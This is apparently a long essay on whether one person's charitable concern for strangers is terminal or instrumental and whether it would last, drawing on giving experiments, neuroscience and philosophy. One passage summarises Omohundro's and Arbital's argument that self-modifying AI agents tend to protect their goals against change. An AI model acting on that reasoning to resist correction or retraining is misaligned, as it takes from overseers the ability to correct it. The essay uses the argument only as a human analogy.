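For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers to homes in towns near Chicago. Some households received a doorknob flyer the day before with the time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When it included a box to tick to decline the visit, giving fell by 28 to 42 per cent, mostly because there were fewer gifts of under $10. The researchers estimated that refusing a fundraiser for a local charity in person felt as bad as losing $3.80.

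So much of the small giving at the door seems to depend on the difficulty of saying no. But more than half of the giving continued when people had an easy way to avoid it, and the larger gifts were the least affected. Batson's group also found that people who felt for Janet still offered help in secret, although the replication leaves that result in doubt. Pressure seems to matter most when people have to refuse someone face to face and have little interest in the cause. Mara's monthly transfer is different because nobody calls to collect it and she could cancel it without speaking to anyone. But if her friends know that she gives, she may be giving to avoid having to tell them that she has stopped.

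### Looking for motives in the brain

The same gift can come from different motives, so some researchers have looked for the difference in the brain. In a 2007 brain-scanning experiment, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart moved money from participants' accounts to a charity's, sometimes with their consent and sometimes as a compulsory tax. Brain areas associated with reward became more active even when the transfer was compulsory, which fits pure altruism, and more active still when it was voluntary, which fits warm glow.

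People who find the charity's gain rewarding don't necessarily want it for the sake of the reward, just as Mara doesn't necessarily want an outbreak to end for the pleasure of hearing that it has.

Hein and colleagues (2016), in *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives*, tried to distinguish empathy from reciprocity. They induced empathy by having participants watch a partner receive painful shocks, and reciprocity by having a partner give up money to spare the participant from shocks. Participants then divided money between themselves and the partner while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers concentrated on the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, which are involved in responding to others' pain, and the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward.

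The connectivity between these regions, meaning the estimated influence of each region on the others, revealed which motive a participant had, but how active the regions were did not. With empathy, the main influence ran from the cingulate to the insula. With reciprocity, the insula also strongly influenced the cingulate, and it influenced the striatum even more strongly. The researchers could use these patterns to classify participants' motives better than chance.

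The result is ingenious, but a scan of Mara's brain would not be conclusive evidence of her motive. Hein's group knew the motives because they had induced them minutes earlier, and a concern that has developed over thirty years may not produce the same pattern of brain activity. They also induced one motive by having people watch someone in pain and the other by having them receive a favour, so the patterns may partly reflect memories of the shocks or feelings of gratitude. Finally, a method that identifies motives better than chance across a group can still misclassify many of its members.

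Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not answer the friend's question. Someone who feels empathy may be helping others in order to relieve her own distress, and someone returning a favour may want her benefactor to do well for his own sake. To find the brain pattern of a terminal concern, researchers would first need to know which people have one.

The wider literature has the same problem. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (Orui, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of brain activity and bodily responses, and classed 37 as using "core altruistic" tasks based on features of the tasks, such as whether helping required a clear sacrifice from the participant. Several of the 37 used versions of the dictator game, in which, as Dana and colleagues found, some people care mainly about what the recipient expects. How much we can learn about altruism from such studies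 depends on the behavioural evidence that their tasks measure it.

### Wanting the good done for one's own sake

The model's "pure altruist" needn't be an altruist in the psychological sense. EconPort describes the motive as people who "simply demand more of a public good", and a person can demand more of something because she uses it. A man who listens to public radio all day might give to the station to keep it on the air, without caring who pays. If the government taxes him to fund the station, he will cut his gift by the amount of the tax, and an economist who looked only at his choices would classify him as a pure altruist.

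Mara's giving could be like this if she wants children vaccinated so that epidemics won't reach her. That protection is just as good when someone else pays for it. The same is true of relief from upsetting thoughts. If thinking about a child who lost everything in a fire distresses a student, books from the foundation will soothe her as much as books from her would. Ottoni-Wilhelm's students could hardly have expected any practical benefit from picture books for a stranger, but the experiment did not rule out that they wanted to feel better about the child.

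Crowding out can therefore help to show whether Mara wants the vaccinations or wants to be the one who pays for them, but not whether she wants the vaccinations for their own sake. She can test the first question on herself by imagining that a rich man offers to replace her £300 a month to the programme for as long as she gives it nothing. He would otherwise spend the money on his yacht. If she accepts, the children in the programme lose nothing, and she can send her own £300 to another programme that is short of money. If she refuses and keeps paying, children somewhere will go without vaccines so that she can be the one who gives. If she accepts and keeps her £300, she may still want the children vaccinated, but not enough to pay for more vaccinations. If she accepts and sends her £300 to a programme against a disease that could never reach her own country, that would be some evidence that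 she isn't just buying protection for herself.

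## Tracing how the concern was acquired

Suppose Mara remembers that she first gave money at nineteen to win acceptance from a group of students who raised money for vaccinations, and that they praised her for it. This proves that she once gave to win approval, but not that she still does, because a person can begin to want something as a means and end up wanting it for its own sake.

### How a means becomes an end

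In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill described how people can come to want something for itself that they first wanted as a means. People first want money for what it will buy, but some come to want the money more than anything they could spend it on. Mill thought the same could happen with virtue. People first value it because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and after long association they come to feel that it is good in itself.

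Mill also held that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire, so he said that someone who wants virtue for its own sake wants it as a part of her happiness, not as a means to it. If Mara's concern for humanity has become part of what she counts as a happy life, she can't replace it with another source of pleasure, as she could if it were only a way to feel good.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for motives that outlast the need they first served. One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living, later became rich on land, and still longs for the sea. The term doesn't explain why this happens to only some motives. For example, many people work for decades at a job they took for the money and leave as soon as they can afford to.

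Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, suggests a simple explanation for how a desire can outlast the belief that produced it. He imagines Tom, a teenager who wants to make the US Olympic track team and comes to want a long run every day because he believes it will get him there. Years later, Tom knows he will never be fast enough and doesn't think running is a good way to get anything else, but he still wants to run. The desire would have disappeared with the belief only if Tom's mind had kept a record of which belief each desire came from and deleted the desire when the belief changed, and Stich doubts that minds do this.

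A hedonist will say that Tom must still expect running to bring him pleasure, or to spare him the discomfort of a missed run. Stich sets this reply aside because he has assumed, for the sake of argument, that psychological altruism exists, which would make hedonism false. Mara can't assume that altruism exists, since that is part of what she wants to find out. Tom's story shows her how a means could become an end, but she needs other evidence that this has happened to her.

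Stich rejects the purely historical definition, on which a desire that began as a means always stays instrumental, whatever happens to the belief behind it. He points out that egoists and altruists alike would call a desire for another's welfare terminal if the person does not now believe that satisfying it will get her anything else. He seems right, and if he is, Mara's friend can't settle the matter by asking what she wanted at nineteen.

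### Learning to help from other people

Stich's second example is closer to Mara's case. As a child, Emma obeyed the moral norms of her community because she believed God would punish her if she didn't. As an adult, she no longer expects punishment from anyone, but she still wants to obey some of the norms. Stich draws on Chandra Sripada's proposal that natural selection gave people a mechanism for acquiring such desires. A community runs more smoothly when everyone follows the same norms, even if other norms would have worked just as well, so our ancestors could have benefited from absorbing whichever norms they grew up with.

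Stich argues that if a community's norms require people to help, its members will acquire terminal desires to help. Communities with other norms may produce different desires or none. He notes that Batson's participants were all American and nearly all college students, so even if Batson is right about them, altruism might be common in some cultures and rare in others.

This account leaves open whether a person like Emma wants to follow the norm or has learned from it to want sick people to get well. Only the second desire would make her an altruist. Mara's friend would have to ask which kind of desire Mara learned from her student friends.

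### Sorting desires by aim and by origin

*The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018) classifies motives for helping both by what the desire is for and by what kind of process produced it.

| What the desire is for | What produced it | Their name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another's welfare | A mechanism that evolved at least partly because it helped others to reproduce, or one that evolved for neither party's benefit | Classical altruism | A man hears a baby cry and has an inborn urge to soothe it |
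| Another's welfare | A mechanism that evolved only because it helped its owner to reproduce | Non-classical altruism | A child whose playmates reward her for sharing comes to want them to have enough |
| Neither one's own good nor another's | Either kind | Impersonal agency | A volunteer fights his community's enemies for the adventure |
| One's own good | Either kind | Egoism | A farmer helps a neighbour who will then owe him a favour |

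The classification has only four names because it separates desires by origin only when they are for someone else's welfare. It also allows for mixed cases, such as an inborn desire to help that is later strengthened by rewards.

Learning from reward counts as "egoistic" here because it evolved to benefit the learner. Even sea slugs can do it, so a child who learned to share this way need never have had a selfish thought. When Mara was four and her parents praised her for sharing her toys, the praise may have strengthened a wish for the other children to be happy, without her reasoning that sharing would earn praise. At nineteen she did reason that way. Both routes can lead to a terminal desire, but only the second starts with an instrumental one.

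Piccinini and Schulz also predict when each kind of altruism would evolve. Inborn desires to help suit situations that are easy to recognise and in which helping is reliably worthwhile and takes little effort or sacrifice, as with needy children, partners and other relatives, and perhaps injured members of one's group. Learned desires suit situations in which the value of helping changes between generations but stays much the same within a lifetime, so that an animal does better to learn whom to help than to be born knowing. Strangers on another continent don't fit the conditions for inborn desires, so learning probably contributed a good deal to Mara's concern for them.

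### Whether evolution favours terminal concern

Mara's concern for strangers may have grown out of something older, such as parents' care for their children. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson argue that natural selection probably made parental care terminal. Human children need help for many years, and parents who didn't provide it would have had few grandchildren. Selection could have produced parents who want their children to do well for the children's own sake, parents who want only pleasure and freedom from pain but feel good when their children thrive and bad when they suffer, or parents with both motives. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that the altruistic design was less available to evolution or used more energy, so they compare the designs by how reliably each would get children looked after.

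Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, examines Sober and Wilson's arguments. One is that a hedonistic parent will help her child only if believing the child is in trouble causes her enough pain, and this link may fail or be too weak to compete with other pleasures. Stich answers that fear depends on the same kind of link. A person who believes there is a tiger on the path has to become much more frightened than she would be of stubbing her toe, and evolution produced that response. Another argument is that a parent with two motives is more reliable than a parent with one, as a spacecraft is more reliable with backup systems. Stich replies that backups also have disadvantages, which is why people have only one heart and one liver.

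He takes another argument much more seriously. A mother sits up all night with a sick baby and feels worse in the morning than if she had slept. If she looks after the baby only because she expects to feel better, she should learn after a few such nights that it doesn't work, and she will look after the baby less. A mother who wants the baby to be well for its own sake has no such belief for experience to undermine. So the hedonistic design looks fragile, and selection should have favored the altruistic one.

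Stich calls this argument powerful but is not persuaded, because some belief-like states don't respond to evidence. A speaker of English can hold an entirely mistaken theory of English grammar and go on speaking as before, because her opinions about grammar don't affect the rules that guide her speech. Stich calls such states *sub-doxastic*, meaning they lie below the level of ordinary belief. If evolution made the link between helping one's child and feeling better sub-doxastic, no number of bad nights would break it. The hedonistic mother would then be as reliable as the altruistic one, though her desire to help would still be instrumental.

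Stich doesn't claim that parents are like this, only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled it out. But if it is possible, the basic test can mislead. Mara could sincerely give up the belief that helping strangers makes her feel better, find that she still cares about them, and conclude that her concern doesn't depend on her feelings. She would be wrong if she had an unconscious link of the kind Stich describes, because giving up her belief about the link wouldn't remove it. To find out whether she has such a link, someone would have to change the feelings themselves.

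Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, describes the resulting impasse, in which egoistic minds can evolve to behave just as altruistic ones would, and tries to get past it by comparing how much thinking each kind of mind has to do. Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, argues that the difference in cognitive efficiency often puts pressure on organisms to stop being purely egoistic. An egoist has to work out each time whether helping will benefit her. If she is helping a stranger, she has to estimate whether he will return the favour, who else will hear about it and how much their good opinion will benefit her, usually without the information she needs. Someone who simply wants to help people in certain situations can skip the calculation. Piccinini and Schulz accept that egoism may still be the best policy where a favour puts the other person under a clear obligation.

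This is a good argument against the idea that people are calculating egoists deep down. It is weaker against Stich's hedonistic mother, who doesn't calculate either. She has one fixed belief, that helping her child will make her feel better, and acting on it takes hardly more thought than wanting to help the child in the first place.

Piccinini and Schulz also reject the view that egoism is the default and any other motive needs a special explanation. Cells in a body help one another to their own detriment, and insects help by fixed routines, in both cases without wanting anything. Such helping almost certainly came before helping from any desire, selfish or kind. Biology therefore gives little support to the older presumption, which Batson and Shaw accepted, that egoism should be preferred as the simpler theory until someone refutes it.

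### What toddlers do

Another way to trace the origins of concern is to study children before they have had much time to learn what they gain by helping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felix Warneken, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues found that children as young as 18 months help without being asked. When an experimenter drops a clothespin, for example, children cross the room and pick it up for him. They do so even when they have to leave a new toy or get past obstacles, when their caregivers are away, and when nobody rewards them.

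Warneken and Tomasello also found some evidence in 2008 that rewarding toddlers for helping makes them less willing to help once the rewards stop. Rewards should not have had this effect if the toddlers had been helping in order to get things. A likely explanation is that they had wanted to help anyway, and the rewards taught them to see helping as a way to get something.

However, a child of 18 months has already received many months of smiles and thanks. Her parents may have rewarded her for helping before she came to the laboratory. If so, her desire to help may be what Piccinini and Schulz call non-classical altruism. She may even help because she wants the experimenter's approval, which would make her an egoist. The encyclopedia calls this less likely, since children seem to start managing their reputations in sophisticated ways only when they are older, and chimpanzees also help spontaneously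 to some extent. But wanting a smile requires no sophistication, and researchers have not tested selfish explanations of toddlers' helping as thoroughly as Batson tested them in students.

Even if the desire is inborn, it is a desire to help a person in the same room with a problem the child can see. Mara now helps vaccinate children she will never meet, and the toddler studies can't show whether she came to do this by extending that early kindness or by learning that people admire generosity.

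### Whether the division is too clean

All these arguments assume that each of Mara's desires is either terminal or instrumental, but there are several reasons to doubt that minds work this way.

Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that some helping comes from habit or evolved tendencies, with no desire behind it. Habits can outlast the rewards that formed them. If Mara keeps giving only out of habit, her giving neither serves anything she now wants nor expresses a terminal value.

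The researcher Steven Byrnes offers a different reason in posts from 2024 and 2025, which trace much of human kindness to inborn drives for sympathy and approval. On his account, the brain produces a reward signal when a person thinks that someone she likes is happy or that someone she admires approves of her. This signal could sustain a desire without being what the person wants. Suppose Mara finds thoughts of vaccinated children rewarding partly because she imagines, without noticing it, that her old friends are pleased with her. She doesn't help the children to have that experience, and her desire doesn't depend on a belief that helping them is useful for something else, so it is terminal by the usual definition. It might still fade if the imagined approval stopped being rewarding.

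A third reason comes from a comparison with genes. Almost all animals share certain genes for making energy in their cells, and these genes hardly ever change. They are special only because they came early and much else came to depend on them. A biologist could still treat them as evolution's "terminal" genes, with all later ones as mere means of passing them on, and make some correct predictions. Values may build up in the same way. A child has a few early desires and finds ways of satisfying them, those ways become desires of their own, and further desires form around them. On this view, asking which of Mara's values control the others, and which she could most easily replace, is more useful than asking which are terminal.

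Much of this is probably true, especially of values that people acquire in childhood, but it isn't a complete account. Some strategies never become values. People can work at a dull job, for example, without ever coming to value the work for its own sake. People also love some activities from the first try, before those activities could have been useful to them. The comparison with genes also leaves out the distinction behind the basic test, which is that some desires depend on beliefs about consequences and others don't.

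Concern for humanity can be partly terminal and partly instrumental. If Mara was right that she would still give £200 of her £300 a month without gratitude, reputation, a clear conscience or a safer world, it would be reasonable to call her concern mostly terminal with respect to those benefits. She can treat cases that don't fit the division neatly in the same way, by asking how much of her concern she would lose without each belief, habit or reward that may support it.

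### Taking the payoff away

In animal-learning experiments, a rat learns to press a lever because food comes out. The experimenter then disconnects the food and records how often and for how many days the rat keeps pressing. The pressing usually fades, which psychologists call *extinction*. The equivalent test for a person whose altruism began as a way to win approval is to remove the approval and see whether she still wants to help, and for how long.

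Part of the experiment has already taken place in Mara's life. Her parents stopped praising her for sharing her toys about thirty years ago, and the students who admired her giving have scattered and no longer know whether she gives. But the approval of her colleagues and her sister, who think well of her, may have replaced theirs. Moving somewhere where people openly called it foolish to send money abroad would be a clearer test. She would then lose approval by giving, so if she gave as much as before, the wish for approval from those around her could hardly be the reason.

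She would also have to notice the change. If she keeps giving because she hasn't yet realised that her new neighbours disapprove, her giving may still be a means to approval.

Persistence may also be just habit. To check, Mara can see whether she would still help if helping required something different. Suppose the charity closes, and she would have to spend a weekend finding another that vaccinates children as cheaply. A habit of paying one charity wouldn't lead her to look for a new one. If she spends the weekend looking, she wants something that the old payments brought about.

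The most difficult thing to interpret is how long the concern lasts. As a rough model, suppose that an amount T of her monthly giving doesn't depend on approval, while an amount A does, and that once approval stops, A falls by half every h years. After t years she gives

G(t) = T + A × 2^(−t/h).

Two hypothetical people each start by giving £300. The first gives only because of approval, and the effect wears off by half every seven years. The second gives £200 regardless of approval and another £100 because of it, and that £100 halves every six months.

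| Years without approval | All from approval, slow to fade | £200 independent of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £300 | £300 |
| 1 | £272 | £225 |
| 7 | £150 | £200 |
| 14 | £75 | £200 |

After one year the first person looks like the truer altruist. The second person's giving has dropped by a quarter, but it has nearly stopped falling, while the first person's will keep falling towards zero. So Mara should pay more attention to whether her giving levels off than to how much of it is left after a few months. Animals also keep up a behavior longer after its reward stops if the reward came only occasionally, because they take longer to learn that it has stopped. Approval usually comes occasionally too, so a year or two of giving without it is weaker evidence of terminal altruism than it seems.

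If Mara's giving does fall, she may still have cared about the children for their own sake at first and then, like the rewarded toddlers, learned from her friends' praise to treat helping as a way to earn it. Before concluding that she never cared, she could wait to see whether her earlier concern recovers once she is used to going without the praise.

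## Working out whether a terminal value would last

Suppose Mara's giving levels off at £200 a month after years without anyone's approval, and she and her friend agree that most of her concern for humanity is terminal. Even so, Mara may want strangers to do well for their own sake today and no longer want that in ten years.

### Terminal and lasting are different properties

| | Lasting | Fragile |
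|---|---|---|
| **Terminal** | A woman wants her brother to be happy, for his sake, from childhood until she dies | A boy loves a band's music for itself at fourteen and loses interest at sixteen |
| **Instrumental** | A man with type 1 diabetes wants insulin every day of his life, only because it keeps him alive | A commuter wants an umbrella until the rain stops |

The diabetic's desire will outlast the boy's, because the diabetic will always need insulin and know it. In the same way, a shopkeeper who wants his town to prosper only because he needs customers may go on wanting it for fifty years, while a student who cares about humanity for its own sake may stop by the time she is thirty.

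A value can also survive one change but not another. The woman's love for her brother may survive quarrels and his emigration, but not her own dementia. So Mara has to ask whether her concern would survive a particular change, rather than whether it would last in general. To answer that, she needs to know what her concern depends on.

### What a concern can depend on

| What the concern may depend on | How Mara could lose it | What to ask about a coming change |
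|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about means | She stops believing that humanity's welfare gets her something else she wants | Will she still need other people, and know it? |
| Beliefs about its object | She comes to think that people are not what she took them to be | Will she change her mind about what people are, or whether they can suffer? |
| Feelings, and the brain systems behind them | News of a child's death no longer moves her | Will the change affect her ability to feel for others? |
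| Social reinforcement | The people around her stop admiring concern for strangers, or start to mock it | Who will be around her, and what will they admire? |
| Commitments | She no longer feels bound by a pledge, a principle or her idea of who she is | Will she remember her commitments and think they still apply to her? |

If Mara's concern is terminal, it doesn't depend on beliefs about means, but it may depend on any of the other four. The same is true of a motive that has become functionally autonomous, meaning that it has outlived the need it first served. Mara may want children to live for their own sake, but be able to want this only because her brain responds in a certain way to other people's distress. Studies of brain injury and of drugs that change bodily feeling could test how far concern depends on such responses.

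Admiration may sustain Mara's concern even if she doesn't give in order to be admired, just as applause may help a pianist who plays for love of the music to keep practising. This kind of social reinforcement is easy to confuse with a belief that giving is a means to admiration.

A commitment can hide the loss of a terminal value. If Mara's feelings fade and she keeps giving because she signed a pledge, her bank statements will look the same. But her terminal aim may now be to keep her word, and she might stop giving if the charity released her from the pledge.

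One item on the list can also make up for the loss of another. If a donor feels less for the children after a head injury, she may keep giving because of her pledge. If she gives up the pledge instead, she may keep giving because she still feels for them. If both happen, she may have no reason left to give. Mara should therefore check each change she faces against the whole list, and worry most about changes that affect several items together.

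### Why someone would protect her terminal values

According to one well-known argument, terminal values tend to last because whoever has them will defend them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi. In the version in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi expects that he would act on that desire and more people would die. He doesn't want people to be murdered, so he refuses. He might be delighted with his murders after taking the pill, but he judges that future by what he wants now.

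In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro applies this reasoning to artificial systems that can change their own programs. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then act against what it had wanted, so while it still loves books, it has good reason to guard against such a change. The reasoning applies equally to a person who can tell which changes would alter her values and can refuse them.

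Omohundro allows for three kinds of exception. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own goals, such as wanting to have different ones. It might delete part of a long list of goals to save space. Or it might make itself want revenge in order to deter enemies. In the same way, a mild shopkeeper might be safer if he became willing to ruin himself to punish a thief, as long as thieves knew it.

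A more common exception arises because protecting a value is only a means to satisfying it. Suppose Mara's gifts will pay to vaccinate 50 children a year for the next thirty years, or 1,500 in all. If she took a job at a bank, she could pay for 150 a year, but she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she would soon stop caring and give nothing. The expected total is then 0.6 × 150 × 30 = 2,700. If she wants as many children as possible to be vaccinated, she should take the job, even though she may lose the value that led her to take it.

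The argument also applies only to what a person really wants. Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot with a counter of games won. If the robot's goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the number without playing, but if its goal is to win games, it gains nothing by changing the counter. Similarly, if Mara only wants to feel that people are doing well, she has no reason to refuse a drug that would give her this feeling and remove her concern for them.

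Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that someone who gives up a goal never fails to do what a goal she currently has requires, because she pursues the goal until she gives it up, and after that it is no longer hers. In a discussion of the paper, one of them adds that a person who thinks an act is wrong may have a moral reason not to become someone who would do it, but this reason isn't instrumental.

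Their objection seems right about a goal that simply fades, since a person who wakes up without her old ambition hasn't made a mistake in reasoning. It is much less convincing about Gandhi. If he swallowed the pill, he would do so while still wanting people not to be murdered, and he would expect it to lead to murders. In any case, Mara's friend wants to predict what she will do, not judge whether she is rational. If she cares about strangers when someone offers her the pill, and she understands what it does, she will probably refuse it.

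### Foresight, control and a clear view

Arbital distinguishes between wanting stable values and having them. An agent will want stable values if it cares about outcomes and understands how its future choices will affect them. To have stable values, it must also know how to change itself without damaging its values, or be cautious enough not to try. People often lack the necessary foresight, control and understanding of their own values.

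Gandhi knows how the pill would change him because somebody tells him. Most things that change people's values don't come with a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love changes people by small steps. Smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't transform a person, but decades later she may find that the relationship has completely changed her plans and preferences. Mara could lose her concern for strangers just as gradually, by leaving the charity's letters unread one evening after another because she preferred to do something else. The encyclopedia also cites research by Molouki and colleagues suggesting that people tend to expect to change for the better. If Mara shares this tendency, she will underestimate her chance of becoming callous.

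Even a person who sees a change coming may lack *control* over it. Gandhi can refuse a pill, but a stroke could change him without his consent, and Mara can't decide how much the news will move her in twenty years. She can control some of her surroundings, for example by staying in touch with friends who also give.

She also needs to know clearly what she values. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can overlook even a reversal of their own moral opinions, and someone who doesn't notice that her values have changed can't defend them. She also can't reliably protect a value she has misidentified. For example, if Mara thinks she is loyal to humanity as a group when she really cares about anyone who can suffer, she may turn down a change that would have left that concern intact.

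So the Gandhi's pill argument gives Mara some reassurance about changes she knowingly chooses, but little about other changes. Having surgery with a known risk of emotional numbness is much more like taking the pill than changing gradually over thirty years is.

### The Russian who bound his future self

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who knows that his ideals may fade and can't prevent it. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does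 lose them, and asks her to revoke the document.

Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can ignore your begging because addiction is clouding your judgement, but the Russian is thinking clearly, and most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him. If a general tells his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit thinks the wife can still reasonably believe that her husband can't release her. She made her promise to the young man she loved, and she may regard the middle-aged landowner as a "later self" who has replaced him.

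The young man's plan preserves the effects of his value but not the value itself. The peasants will get their land from a man who no longer cares about them. Mara could do something similar by putting money she can't take back into a trust for vaccinations. This would be sensible if she is mainly worried about the children, but it wouldn't answer her friend's question about what she will care about.

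The Russian may know more at fifty than he did at twenty-five. Perhaps he has seen peasants receive land without tools or seed and lose it to moneylenders within a year. If so, calling him a corrupted later self would be a way of refusing to listen to him. Parfit admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and that people can use such talk insincerely, although he thinks the wife is sincere. The Russian would have done better to ask her to refuse unless he could convince her that the gift would harm the peasants. That promise would protect his ideals while letting him correct his mistakes about farming.

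### Changes that nobody can foresee

The Russian had a good idea of how he would change. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't foresee how some of the most important experiences will change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such an experience teaches a person something she couldn't have known without having it, and also changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child. Tasting an unfamiliar food, by contrast, usually teaches a person something new without changing her core preferences.

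Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, so she can't know how much she will value it. Her values may also change once the child is born, and she can't tell in advance which values she will be judging by. If she can't say how good each outcome would be, she can't compare the expected utilities of her options, so she can't use that comparison to choose rationally based on what her life will be like.

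Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply with the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe, and it seems rational to look. Richard Pettigrew suggests that people can also collect evidence about how an experience changes others' preferences, and take those changes into account. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't basing her choice on what the experience will be like for her, and that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future self as if it were somebody else.

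Paul's answer matters less for Mara's question, though it may be a good one for a person who wants to make an authentic choice about her own life. Mara doesn't need to know what motherhood feels like to predict whether she will still give to strangers after she becomes a mother. If 80 of 100 donors like her were still giving ten years after having children, she can reasonably estimate her own chance at about 80%.

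Mara needs figures for people like her. Suppose, in an example from Sarah Moss, that half of the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't assume she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous. Likewise, Mara can't rely on a figure for donors in general if most of them give through a payroll scheme they have forgotten about. If nobody has yet gone through the change she faces, as with an upload, she has no figures and must reason from the list of what her concern depends on.

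Pettigrew's method also conflicts with the argument about Gandhi. Pettigrew would have people combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. If Gandhi gave a lot of weight to a future self who enjoys killing, he would have some reason to take the pill. He is surely right not to give that self so much weight, since the victims matter more to him than his own later satisfaction. But Mara might reasonably give some weight to a future self who merely wanted to spend more on her own children. So how strongly she would protect her concern for strangers depends partly on how much weight she gives to the self she may become.

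### When the object turns out to be different

What a person learns can also throw her values into doubt. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of coins, furniture, people and pets, and its goals refer to these things. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model contains no coins, so the robot can't apply its goals to anything, and it crashes. Peter de Blanc coined the term *ontological crisis* for this kind of problem.

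Dai thinks people are vulnerable to the same problem. In daily life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and lifeless matter, and we think of pain as something that belongs to a person. Physics doesn't describe the world this way, so we keep the everyday picture and use physics only when we need it. Dai doubts that this will work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. If Mara cares about each person's welfare, she may then be unable to tell how many people there are.

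LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Dai disagrees because a former believer's picture of the world loses only God and still contains herself, other people and matter. He is right that little of the picture has changed, but the effect on a person's values depends on how much those values relied on God. A man who helped the poor because God loves them would have more to rethink than one who went to church for the singing.

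It also matters whether the object of a value turns out not to exist or just to be made of something unexpected, a distinction one of Dai's readers drew. Apples are still apples even though they consist of atoms. Likewise, if Mara learns that people are collections of particles, they can still fall ill and be afraid, so she has as much reason to care as before. She would have a problem only if she came to believe that nobody feels anything.

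A change of this kind can be a correction of Mara's value rather than a loss. She *corrects* a concern when new facts lead her to change it by standards she already had. If she discovers that a charity invented the children in its letters, she will stop caring about those children but still care about children. She *loses* a concern when injury, boredom or new company removes the standards themselves. To tell which has happened, her friend can ask whether the earlier Mara, given the same facts, would have changed her mind in the same way. If so, the change is a correction. In Dai's hardest cases, her old standards may not settle the question, just as the robot's goals didn't define which particles count as a coin. Whatever she then decides will be partly a new value.

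The same question helps with the Russian. If he changed his mind because the gift would leave the peasants hungry, he still has his ideals and has corrected a belief about how to serve them. He has lost those ideals if he changed his mind because he enjoys owning land. His wife should be careful about accepting the reason he gives, since people are good at finding reasons for what they already want. If he began to find fault with the peasants in the same year he inherited the estate, she might suspect that he just wants to keep the land.

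### What happens in ordinary lives

Long-running studies suggest that adults' values are fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people mostly kept their position relative to one another. That could happen even if everyone's values changed. If they had all become a little more selfish, for example, the people who cared most about others could still have been the same ones.

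The psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied a much longer period. In the 1930s, many students from conservative families became more liberal while at Bennington College, a women's college in Vermont. Most were still liberal when researchers returned to them some twenty-five and fifty years later. Newcomb thought this was partly because the women had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them. If so, their views lasted partly through social reinforcement that they had arranged themselves, perhaps unintentionally. But they were a privileged group from a single college, and political opinions aren't the same as concern for humanity.

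Figures from the effective altruism movement are less encouraging, and they concern people more like Mara. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), Joey Savoie looked at about forty people he had known in the movement five years earlier, when all of them devoted a substantial share of their money or time to doing good. By his count, more than half no longer did so. *Value drift* is gradual, unchosen change in what a person values, but Savoie's figures can't show how much of the decline it caused. Some people may have left the movement and gone on helping others in ways he didn't see, or kept their concern and run out of money. His sample was also small and made up of his own acquaintances, and he relied on his own judgement of each.

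Surveys of the movement's members reach more people, but those who have left are the least likely to answer, so the results overstate how many stay. Researchers can try to match respondents from one year to the next by email address, but they may then count someone who has only changed her address as having left.

Mara has been giving for fifteen years, so she shouldn't estimate her risk of stopping from a newcomer's. Suppose that half of all newcomers have a 25 per cent chance of stopping each year, and the other half a 2 per cent chance. Of every 100 newcomers, about 57 will still be giving after five years and about 38 after fifteen. Nearly all of those 38 will be from the steadier half, so someone who has lasted as long as Mara has only about a 2 per cent chance of stopping in the next year. That figure is for a year in which her brain, friends and beliefs about people stay much the same.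 Her risk could be far higher in a year when surgeons remove part of her brain.

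## Evidence from damaged brains and altered bodily feeling

Strokes, tumours, dementia and painkillers can all change how much a person feels for others. Psychologists have tested whether people affected in these ways still help others, and the results are Mara's best available evidence of how surgery might affect her concern for strangers.

### What a loss can reveal

A brain scan can show that an area is active when someone helps, but not that the area contributes to helping. If people with damage there help less than people with damage elsewhere, it probably does contribute. Studies of brain damage can therefore test one of the things Mara's concern may depend on, her feelings and the brain systems behind them.

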